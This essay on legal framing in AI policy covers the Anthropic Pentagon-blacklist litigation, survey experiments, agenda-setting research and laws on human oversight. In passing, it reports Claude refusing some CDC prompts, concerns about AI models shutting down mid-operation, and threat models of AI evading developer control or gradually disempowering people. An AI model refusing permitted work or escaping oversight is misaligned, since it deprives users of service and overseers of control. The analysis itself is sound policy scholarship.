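Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the 2010 law. The government's written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin rejected outright only one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, which was also the claim closest to a structural question.

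In the Washington case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it was reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after it refused the department's terms. He took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) had reported in May that she called the designation a "spectacular overreach".

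On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not replied by 20 November. The San Francisco case may also continue, since Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was likely to appeal.

### How the public question changed

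In January the debate was about what the military should do with AI. Amodei published an essay that month about AI-enabled totalitarianism, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and repeated his argument in a *New York Times* interview on 12 February. At the end of February, Trump and Hegseth changed the subject to who was in charge. Trump wrote that he would never let a "woke company" dictate how the military fights, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

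Nobody really disputed that a supplier may refuse to sell. Hegseth had told Amodei that there were other vendors, Amodei had offered to help the department move to one of them, and Lin wrote that the department could choose any vendor it liked. The blacklist raised a harder question, whether Hegseth's measures were lawful, which a court could answer. Lawfare's review of that week accepted that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability, but then turned to the legal question.

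Coverage of the case then moved steadily further from surveillance and weapons:

- In April, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported on whether the designation would stay in force during the case.
- In May, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) focused on whether judges may second-guess a defence secretary.
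- By the time of Lin's August ruling, Axios covered the original disagreement in a few lines of background.
- On the day of the September ruling, the headline Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) put the dispute as one between contract terms and speech.
- A week later, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a computer industry association, was about uncertainty for contractors.
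- In mid-October, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary to interpret the 2018 law.
- In November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, estimated the chance of a rehearing from the full court's record since 2018.

Critics of legal framing would predict this sequence, but most of these articles were written for lawyers and contractors, whose work involves procurement law. A count of general news stories, like the counts for drone strikes, would be better evidence. The government also did much to change the subject by blacklisting Anthropic. If Hegseth had bought from another company instead, Anthropic would have had no blacklist to sue over, and the argument about surveillance might have faded even sooner.

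Several things kept the first question under discussion. The lawsuits made public Amodei's emails about surveillance and the terms on which the military had been using Claude. Lin began the March ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, by saying that the case "touches on an important public debate". Briefs supporting Anthropic came from Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, and two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Harold Koh, who had defended the legality of Obama's drone strikes in 2010, was one of the lawyers for a group of former national security officials. The military also had to answer questions about its use of AI in the war with Iran, and it said that humans made the final decisions.

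Although the lawsuit was about procurement, the Washington ruling settled, at least for now, who should weigh the risks of a new technology. Katsas wrote that this was the defence secretary's job, which was not the answer Anthropic wanted.

### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is the democratic one that voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's terms of use. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, soldiers would have to fight under many private codes written by strangers. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

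Michael also said in a declaration that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Few commanders would accept that. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model once the department had it, but a company can still train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The department tests each model before using it, which should catch most such refusals, though perhaps not all.

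These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons to forbid a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

The government's position also depends on an independent check on what is lawful. In practice, the department's own lawyers decide first, often in secret, and few outsiders have standing to challenge their decisions. The department considers its boat strikes lawful. A contract that permits "any lawful use" therefore permits, for most practical purposes, any use the department's lawyers approve.

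Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with the technology, and that the people who built Claude knew best where it failed. The first argument is persuasive about surveillance, where the gap between law and technology is easy to demonstrate. But Anthropic alone had decided that offensive cyber operations were acceptable and mass surveillance was not, and a later chief executive could decide differently. It also had no way to enforce its terms and could not stop a competitor from offering looser ones.

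Other critics thought neither side should settle the matter. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued in February that Congress should make the rules for military AI. A contract binds only those who sign it. The teacher whose location records the government buys could not enforce Anthropic's terms or OpenAI's, and may never learn what they are. A statute would be public and would apply to the department and every supplier. Both sides would find it hard to object in principle, because the government says elected officials should set the limits and Amodei says the law needs updating.

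Congress has known about the surveillance gap for years without closing it. In 2024 the House passed a bill requiring a court order before agencies could buy data like the teacher's, but the Senate never voted on it. In March 2026 the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to restrict the military's use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing, but it had little chance of passing a Republican Congress. Rozenshtein may be right about who should decide, but a company offered a contract still has to sign or refuse it before Congress acts.

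## Whether legal arguments persuade and whether they displace other concerns

As the Anthropic case went through the courts, articles about it discussed surveillance less and less. This does not show that their readers cared less about surveillance, or that the legal argument changed anyone's mind about military AI. Critics of legal framing think legal arguments displace other concerns, while its defenders think they persuade people whom other arguments do not. Political scientists have tested the defenders' claim fairly directly in research on drone strikes. The evidence on displacement comes from other subjects, mainly climate change and the fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

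### Legal criticism of drone strikes

In September 2013, four months after Obama announced tighter rules for drone strikes, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace surveyed about 2,000 American adults. They describe the experiment in OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*. Most respondents read a short argument before saying whether they supported the strikes. The researchers attributed it either to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed forces), who defended the strikes, or to the United Nations or a human rights group such as Human Rights Watch, which criticised them, as in the real debate. It addressed whether the strikes worked, whether they violated other countries' sovereignty, or whether they did enough to protect civilians. A baseline group read no argument.

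Support was 6 to 8 points lower than in the baseline group when the UN or the human rights group made either legal criticism. The drop was about half as large when they said the strikes did not work. The Joint Chiefs' arguments made little difference. Polls at the time showed solid majorities for drone strikes, and Kreps and Wallace estimated that a drop of this size would leave the public much more evenly split. The published article, *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* (Kreps and Wallace, 2016), also concludes that outside critics have most influence when they argue about law.

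The comparison between legal and military criticism is less reliable than it sounds. There were ten groups, one for each combination of three speakers and three subjects, plus a baseline. If the groups were similar in size, each had about 200 people, and chance could easily produce a gap of three or four points.

The weak effect of the Joint Chiefs' arguments is some evidence against Moyn's idea that talk of legality made the war on terror easier to accept. If a general's assurance that strikes are lawful does little to persuade people, Brennan's and Koh's speeches may not have persuaded many either. But by September 2013 respondents had been hearing the government's case for three years, so one more sentence of it may have added nothing.

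Kreps also ran an experiment on how pollsters word their questions, and described it on the politics site Good Authority. An NBC and *Wall Street Journal* poll had included a question about using drones "to kill suspected members of Al Qaeda and other terrorists". Such wording presents the targets as terrorists and leaves out bystanders, although critics disputed these points. Kreps varied what the question implied about whether the strikes respected the rules that protect civilians and whether domestic or international law authorised them.

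About 52 per cent of respondents supported the strikes when the question used the usual wording. Support fell to between 27 and 29 per cent when the question raised doubts about who the targets were or mentioned harm to civilians. Wording about legal authorisation had no statistically significant effect.

The pollsters had included the government's answer to a legal question in their own question, and then reported that Americans approved of drones. But the result only partly supports the idea that legal arguments persuade. Respondents reacted strongly to the possibility that missiles were killing the wrong people and hardly at all to the possibility that nobody had lawfully authorised the strikes. Perhaps they were against killing bystanders, which is a moral objection as well as a legal one. Neither experiment could separate the two, because neither had a group who read that the strikes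 killed civilians but were lawful, as such strikes often are under the laws of war.

It is harder to explain why criticism about sovereignty worked in the 2013 experiment, since it is as abstract as criticism about authorisation. One difference is that respondents in 2013 heard it from the UN or a human rights group, whereas the poll wording included no source. People may take a legal objection more seriously when they know who is making it.

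Paul Lushenko's *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) suggests that people also care who controls the strikes. France and the United States have both used drones against militants in Africa, with the same type of aircraft and similar results, but the public seems to see French strikes as more legitimate. In a survey experiment in March 2021, Lushenko varied why a country used drones (to support troops in a declared war zone, or to kill leaders elsewhere) and who set the limits meant to protect civilians (the country alone, or several countries together). Strikes seemed more legitimate to respondents when other countries appeared to have some control over them. Respondents could even excuse a country for killing civilians if it accepted limits set with other countries and used drones only to support troops.

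This finding is useful to both sides. Respondents cared about who supervises a weapon, which is a structural question, so the public can evidently think about such questions when a survey raises them. But they responded to the *appearance* of supervision, and an appearance that excuses civilian deaths is what Moyn means by legitimation.

### How far the experiments reach

OpenGlobalRights' *When it comes to drones do Americans really care about international law*, a reply to Kreps and Wallace, points out that their experiment offered no alternative to drones. Americans may like drones chiefly because no American pilot dies, and respondents who turn against an illegal drone strike might accept it again if the alternative were sending soldiers. The reply proposes describing the same strike to all respondents, but telling some that drones would carry it out and others that ground troops would.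 It also questions whether people who pay so little attention to foreign policy know much international law. In January 2013, 83 per cent of Americans wanted Obama to concentrate on domestic policy and 6 per cent on foreign policy.

However, respondents' ignorance of the law may not be a serious objection, because they do not need to know the law to be bothered when the UN says that somebody has broken it.

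The drone result also fits a wider pattern. In *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* (2021), Chilton and Linos review experiments on torture and other subjects, and report that in American studies, arguments from international law and norms move opinion by 4 to 20 points. Several studies found large shifts among Republicans, which surprised scholars who thought of international law as a Democratic cause. Similarly, the second boat strike troubled Republicans who had accepted the campaign.

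Chilton and Linos list several reasons for caution. One is *pretreatment*: people in the comparison group may already have heard the argument outside the experiment, which would make the measured effect too small. Another is that most of the samples are American. One study found similar responses in India and Australia, but some researchers found a backlash in countries where international law is a bitter political subject, such as Israel and Turkey. A third is that voters may change their minds without caring enough for politicians to notice. Congress let the drone campaign continue despite a few extra points of opposition.

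Asking people for their views may also do harm. *Breaking Bad* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, 2020) found that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes left them with a poorer understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war, and that reading the results of earlier surveys could increase support for such crimes. A plausible reason is that asking whether someone approves of shooting prisoners implies that the matter is open. A newspaper could have a similar effect by staging a debate between two lawyers about whether a clearly illegal order was legal.

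Together, the experiments provide fair evidence that legal criticism can persuade ordinary people by a modest amount, at least when it comes from a recognised body and concerns harm to civilians. They do not show whether the people it persuaded went on to ask who should hold the power to order strikes, because the researchers asked only about support.

### Issues that compete and issues that help each other

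The idea that attention to one issue reduces attention to another has a long history in agenda-setting research. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, explicitly treated public attention as a zero-sum game, in which one issue gains attention only when others lose it. Hilgartner and Bosk had already argued that newspapers and legislatures have limited capacity, and Zhu gave figures for such limits. A network newscast ran for about 22 minutes without advertisements and had room for 12 to 15 stories, and *The New York Times* put seven or eight on its front page. Even when pollsters let people name as many important problems as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

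Zhu then wrote a model of how concern moves from one issue to another. For an issue with a single rival, it is

ΔP = b × (M × Q) − c × (N × P)

P is the share of the public who name the issue as the most important problem, and ΔP is its change from one week to the next. Q is the share who name the rival. M is the amount of news about the issue, and N is the amount about the rival. P, Q, M and N are all the previous week's figures. b and c measure how strongly news wins people over. The first half of the formula describes people who switch to the issue from its rival, and the second half those who leave it.

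Suppose 30 per cent of the public named the war as their main concern last week and 10 per cent named the budget deficit. A story about the deficit can win over some of the 30 per cent, while a story about the war can win over only some of the 10 per cent. A neglected issue therefore has the most to gain from each story. If this is right, stories about a city's dependence on its software vendor would win many people over, since hardly anyone worries about it now, though it would be difficult to get them published.

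Zhu tested the model on the federal deficit, the Persian Gulf crisis and the recession, using 48 weeks of news from June 1990 to April 1991. The results for the deficit and the war matched its predictions. Deficit news shifted people's concern from the war to the deficit around the time of the October 1990 government shutdown, and war news did the reverse after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached. Contrary to the model, news about the war or the deficit made more people name the recession as a concern, probably because reporters kept speculating about the damage to the economy. Recession news seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but that effect was not statistically significant.

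The test has obvious weaknesses. Zhu had only 16 polls for the 48 weeks and estimated the missing weeks, and the three issues together made up only 40 per cent of the public's answers. Asking for "the most important problem" also forces issues to compete, because a person who names the war usually doesn't name the deficit. Still, competition between issues seems common. Zhu and Winson Peng later studied 60 years of the American public agenda and found that issues competed more often than they cooperated or coexisted, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a notice from the research centre Zhu directs.

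Of Zhu's three issues, the recession is the most interesting for the debate on legal framing. Reporters covering the war also mentioned the economy. Similarly, a reporter who covers a lawsuit over refusal letters may easily mention the city's dependence on its vendor, because both concern the same software. Zhu also cites a study of news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, in which coverage of each either had no effect on coverage of the others or increased it.

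But two sides of one story can also compete for attention. After the South Korean ferry *Sewol* sank in April 2014, killing about 300 people, most of them schoolchildren, the public blamed both the government and the ferry's owner. Jang and Park (2017), in *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, followed Twitter, blogs and online news for four months and found that attention to one displaced attention to the other. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the critics' claim because it concerns rival accounts of the same event. But it measured only attention, and does not show that Koreans who read about the owner blamed the government less.

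### Attention and worry in the pandemic

The best evidence that attention and worry behave differently comes from research on climate change. Psychologist Elke Weber's *finite pool of worry* hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat reduces their concern about old ones. The 2008 financial crisis seemed to confirm this, because concern about the climate fell in Britain and the United States during the recession. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much bigger test.

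In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues compared surveys, Twitter and the news in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. The team's early summary, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reports that people who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about the climate too. It also reports that as news coverage of COVID-19 rose, coverage of terrorism fell and coverage of unemployment and the economy increased. This matches Zhu's pattern, in which an unrelated issue loses space and a related one gains it.

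In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. Their answers did not change significantly on three of four measures of how serious climate change was. On the fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Three months into Britain's lockdown, 55 per cent chose climate change as the biggest future threat to the world and 33 per cent chose COVID-19. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets that mentioned the climate fell from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that sharing of climate content on Facebook in the United States fell by 80 per cent in the spring of 2020 and recovered only briefly, during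 that autumn's wildfires.

Other results are mixed. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) cites evidence that climate concern fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. It also describes an experiment in which Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression alongside climate change supported climate policy less than those who read about climate change alone. In the paper's own telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, 52 per cent said that the war had completely changed their lives, and 49 per cent were rather or very worried about extreme weather linked to climate change. The war had clearly not displaced climate concern entirely, though we don't know how many people would have been worried in peacetime.

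These findings may not apply to AI, for two reasons. First, climate change had been in the news for thirty years before the pandemic, and Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a permanent worry for many people. The risk that staff in a benefits office will forget how to assess a claim is not an established worry of this kind. Second, worry may fall some time after attention does. CU Boulder's *waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which people found an environmental risk more frightening after their attention was briefly directed to it. When Evensen's team surveyed its respondents again in June 2020, the climate had been missing from British conversation for only about three months.

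### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

In AI policy, people have mostly complained that broad fears displace narrower concerns, which is the reverse of the critics' complaint about law. In spring 2023 prominent researchers warned that AI might cause human extinction, and others replied that this distracted from biased software and lost jobs. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said that a ghost story was being used to "hijack attention". Nick Clegg of Meta, a company Whittaker seldom agrees with, made a similar complaint that autumn.

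The evidence from that year gives them little support, though it is thin. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after the warnings. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. However, three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with extreme dangers.

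None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and argues that each needs causal evidence. It notes, for example, that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment boom and the talk of extinction. ChatGPT could also have raised interest in bias, which would hide any distraction.

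Experiments avoid this problem. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second study. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophe for humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

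Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this mixed up two questions, so in later studies they asked separately how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how far people who read the catastrophe headlines differed from the control group. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

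| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capacity to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, and they also slightly raised most ratings of present harms. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). That fall did not recur in the third study, which was larger. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. The distraction hypothesis looks wrong, at least in the form that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias.

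But the design could easily miss a subtler kind of distraction. The questionnaire listed present harms, so it would have reminded participants of any that the headlines had made them forget. Newspaper readers get no such list, and distraction would mean that they never think of those harms. Participants could also rate every concern highly, without having to choose among them. The experiments also measured the effect of reading once, while Whittaker complained about months of headlines. Finally, they tested whether a large, remote worry displaces smaller and nearer ones, while critics of legal framing fear the reverse. Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, and some participants read only about present harms, so anyone could check whether those participants became less worried about catastrophe.

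The October 2025 study *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones they thought most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and those about inequality and mental health also did poorly.

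The test measures how much each message appeals to people, but it cannot show that one concern displaces another, because a message could win only if others lost. It does help explain why it is hard to interest people in structural questions. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand stricter rules, argue that people respond to what they can picture happening to themselves or their families, and a file format is hard to picture that way. In the focus groups, people who worried about their jobs also seldom connected the worry with politics, and tended to think that retraining was their own responsibility.

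The same paper also contains some evidence in favour of legal framing. Even after the extinction warnings of 2023, Americans hardly ever searched Google for "AI regulation" until late August 2025. That was when newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide, and his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI. The lawsuit seems to have done more to interest people in regulation than a statement signed by hundreds of experts. The death probably mattered more than the lawsuit, but the suit put the story in the news and named a company as responsible.

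### Space in institutions

None of these studies tests whether legal framing displaces structural questions. The drone experiments varied legal arguments but measured only support, and the AI experiments measured displacement but did not vary legal arguments. Both also studied individuals, whereas most of the critics' examples, including the displacement Moyn describes, concern newspapers, courts and governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

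Institutions could well have to neglect some concerns to attend to others, even if individuals don't. People can worry more about everything at once, and the pandemic surveys suggest that many did. But a newspaper's front page has room for only so many stories. A committee that invites a lawyer to explain discrimination law has one seat fewer for a retired caseworker, and a council that spends its evening on refusal letters has less time for the vendor's contract. Zhu thought the best measure of what policymakers care about was the budget, where money spent on one thing isn't available for another.

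*Brainrot* (2026) suggests that AI developers focus their safety work on risks that the law already covers, such as discrimination and hate speech, because breaking the law can lead to fines or a ban. In its account, slower harms, such as loss of skills and addiction to chatbots, get less attention as a result. That would fit Saeri and colleagues' finding that large companies acknowledge discrimination far more often than loss of human agency. *Brainrot* offers this as one of five explanations, along with companies' commercial interests and the difficulty of identifying some harms, and says that future work should test them.

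Institutions can make more room for new issues than these examples suggest. A council can hold another meeting, and a website has no front page in Zhu's sense, though it has a limited number of reporters. One hearing can also cover several questions, as Biden's order did. A lawsuit may even add to coverage by giving reporters a reason to write about an AI system that nobody had written about before. Total attention could therefore grow while the share given to structural questions shrinks, which would give both sides some support.

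If an issue loses space in public debate, people could eventually worry about it less too. Residents may be quite able to worry about the vendor's contract alongside their other concerns, but they need to hear about it first.

### A study of legal framing

A researcher could test the critics' claim on the welfare system. About 3,400 people would first read the same neutral description of it, which would mention the appeals process, the caseworkers and the vendor. The researcher would then randomly assign them to four groups and give each group two short news stories a day for five days:

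- one story about the lawsuit over the refusal letters and one about the city's dependence on its vendor;
- one story about the dependence and one unrelated local story;
- one story about the lawsuit and one unrelated local story;
- two unrelated local stories.

The most informative comparison is between the first two groups, which both read about the dependence, though only one also reads about the lawsuit. Both groups need to read about the dependence because a concern that people never had cannot be displaced. The other two groups would show whether a lawsuit alone prompts people to ask wider questions. Every group reads the same amount, so the amount of reading would not explain any differences.

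The order of the questions would matter as much as the stories. Before naming any problem, the researcher would ask participants what, if anything, the council should ask about the system. Participants would then divide an hour of a council hearing among several topics, and only afterward rate how much each problem worried them. If reading about the lawsuit made people raise the dependence less often and give it fewer minutes but left their ratings unchanged, the result would resemble the pandemic, when attention fell but worry did not. If the ratings fell as well, the critics' strongest claim would be right. If people who read about the lawsuit raised the dependence more often, the defenders would be right.

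The smaller the effect a researcher wants to detect, the larger the sample must be. If 30 per cent of those who read about the dependence mention it unprompted, a study needs about 850 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 24 per cent. With more people, the researcher could also tell half of those who read about the lawsuit that the court had found the letters lawful and the other half that it had not. If a finding of "lawful" made people less interested in the vendor too, that would be evidence of legitimation.

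A separate study would have to test whether lawsuits displace other concerns among editors and council members. Comparing cities with and without a lawsuit would be unreliable, because the cities that get sued probably have worse systems, and worse systems attract complaints of every kind. But judges usually set hearing dates for reasons unrelated to the vendor's contract, so a researcher could count structural stories and council questions in the weeks around each hearing. If the count dropped that week and later rose enough to make up the difference, the lawsuit would only have delayed them. A lower total over the following year would be better evidence of displacement. If the count rose after the court published the city's documents, the lawsuit would have helped to raise structural concerns.

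Schiff and Schiff showed that researchers can also run experiments on legislators by randomly assigning thousands of them to receive different emails. A new experiment could send some a briefing on the lawsuit and others a briefing on the dependence, then record what they clicked and what they asked at later hearings.

Classifying the questions would be the hardest part of any of these studies. "Can a caseworker overrule the software?" is a structural question, but it is also a legal one wherever claimants have a right of appeal. A coder who always counted such questions as legal would find displacement almost everywhere. The coders would need a separate category for questions that are both, and the researcher would have to report whether the result holds when those questions are counted as legal and when they are counted as structural.

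## Laws that address human agency directly

A legislature can turn a question about power into a legal one, for example by requiring that caseworkers be able to overrule the software they use. The European Union has done this for some decisions, and California has included loss of control over AI in a safety law. If such rules work, critics' complaint that legal questions narrow the debate about AI is much weaker, because an argument about what is lawful would also be an argument about human agency.

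### The hardest case for any law

In the welfare example, the city gave up its influence through steps that were all lawful and mostly sensible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same thing happening to a whole civilisation, without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming far more capable.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that governments and markets serve people fairly well. They think this is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Firms need workers, who then spend their wages as customers, and labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to keep people content, and strikes and boycotts no longer threaten them.

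Each handover to AI would make sense to whoever made it. A company that supervises its AI closely may lose business to a rival that does not. People stop training for jobs that machines may soon take, so the machines become harder to do without. Companies can then spend their profits from automation on changing laws and public opinion. Elections might continue while politicians ask AI systems what to legislate and even what the law already is. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

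Their main historical evidence is the *rentier state*, which is funded by oil or similar income and so can ignore its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained responsive, so the need for tax is not the only thing that makes a state serve its citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A pause would give institutions time to adapt, though it would not restore the skills and jobs that people had already given up.

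*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) links this process to the selection of issues. It argues that governments' neglect of dull but important problems, usually attributed to badly allocated attention, itself disempowers people, because institutions come to treat human deliberation as a slow and expensive step and remove it. This is a conjecture about institutions that do not exist yet, but the benefits office with a hundred files a day has already moved some way towards removing deliberation.

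A legal duty needs a trigger, meaning an event or a threshold that makes it apply. Gradual disempowerment has no obvious one.

### The right to a human decision

One European provision of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It replaced a similar rule in a 1995 directive and gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

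Because of the word "solely", the city can say that a person decided if a caseworker signs the refusal. European regulators foresaw this, and their guidelines require that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On that reasoning, a vendor that scores welfare claims might be making the decisions, even if a caseworker signs the letters.

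But the right belongs to a person who has received a decision. It does not help a resident who never claims benefits, or a claimant whose caseworker reads every file carefully but learned everything she knows about assessing claims from the software.

Lawmakers are also revising Article 22, the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The European Commission proposed relaxing it in November 2025, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' first compromise draft dropped the change. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) explains that the member states agreed their position in October 2026 but cannot start negotiating until Parliament has one too. Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, loosened its own version in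 2025 and now allows most fully automated decisions as long as people can ask for a human review.

### Human oversight of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who build and use AI systems, whether or not anyone complains. It treats certain uses as high-risk, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The current rule for these systems, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is that people must be able to oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. If the welfare city were in Europe, its vendor would have to make all this possible, and the city would have to assign trained staff with the authority to do it.

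This comes much closer to the structural question than a lawsuit over a letter, but Article 14 lets the overseer decide not to use the system "in any particular situation". The caseworker may overrule the software on one claim, but the article does not require the office to be able to work without it for a month. It also sets no minimum time for reviewing a file. For systems that identify people remotely, such as facial recognition in the street, two people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can lift that rule for the police, border control, migration and asylum, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty.

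Article 14, the oversight rule, does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but that July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, it will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. The regulation also weakened the duty on employers, who previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI and now need only take measures to support such learning. While delaying the oversight rule, the regulation added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, a harm with a victim and a culprit.

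The Act does not cover AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One reason given in its preamble is that international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. That leaves the case of Davidovic's commander to the talks in Geneva, where Russia has a veto. An intelligence agency that profiles residents using data it has bought could also fall outside the Act.

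### Loss of control in the laws on frontier models

Other rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It addresses "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in "a single incident", for example by evading "the control of its frontier developer or user". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028.

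*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most definitions of loss of control are about an AI system escaping human oversight. It proposes defining control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. According to the paper, control requires the ability to set and change goals, a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to cope with disruption, and parts that do not work against each other. A city that relies on a vendor's software to assess claims lacks capacity if the vendor goes bankrupt and nobody remembers how to assess a claim. California would receive no report of this under SB 53, because the software had always followed its instructions.

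Such a broad definition would be hard to enforce. Chin and colleagues themselves observe that loss of control in this sense has long existed, and a state agency could hardly ask for a report on every instance.

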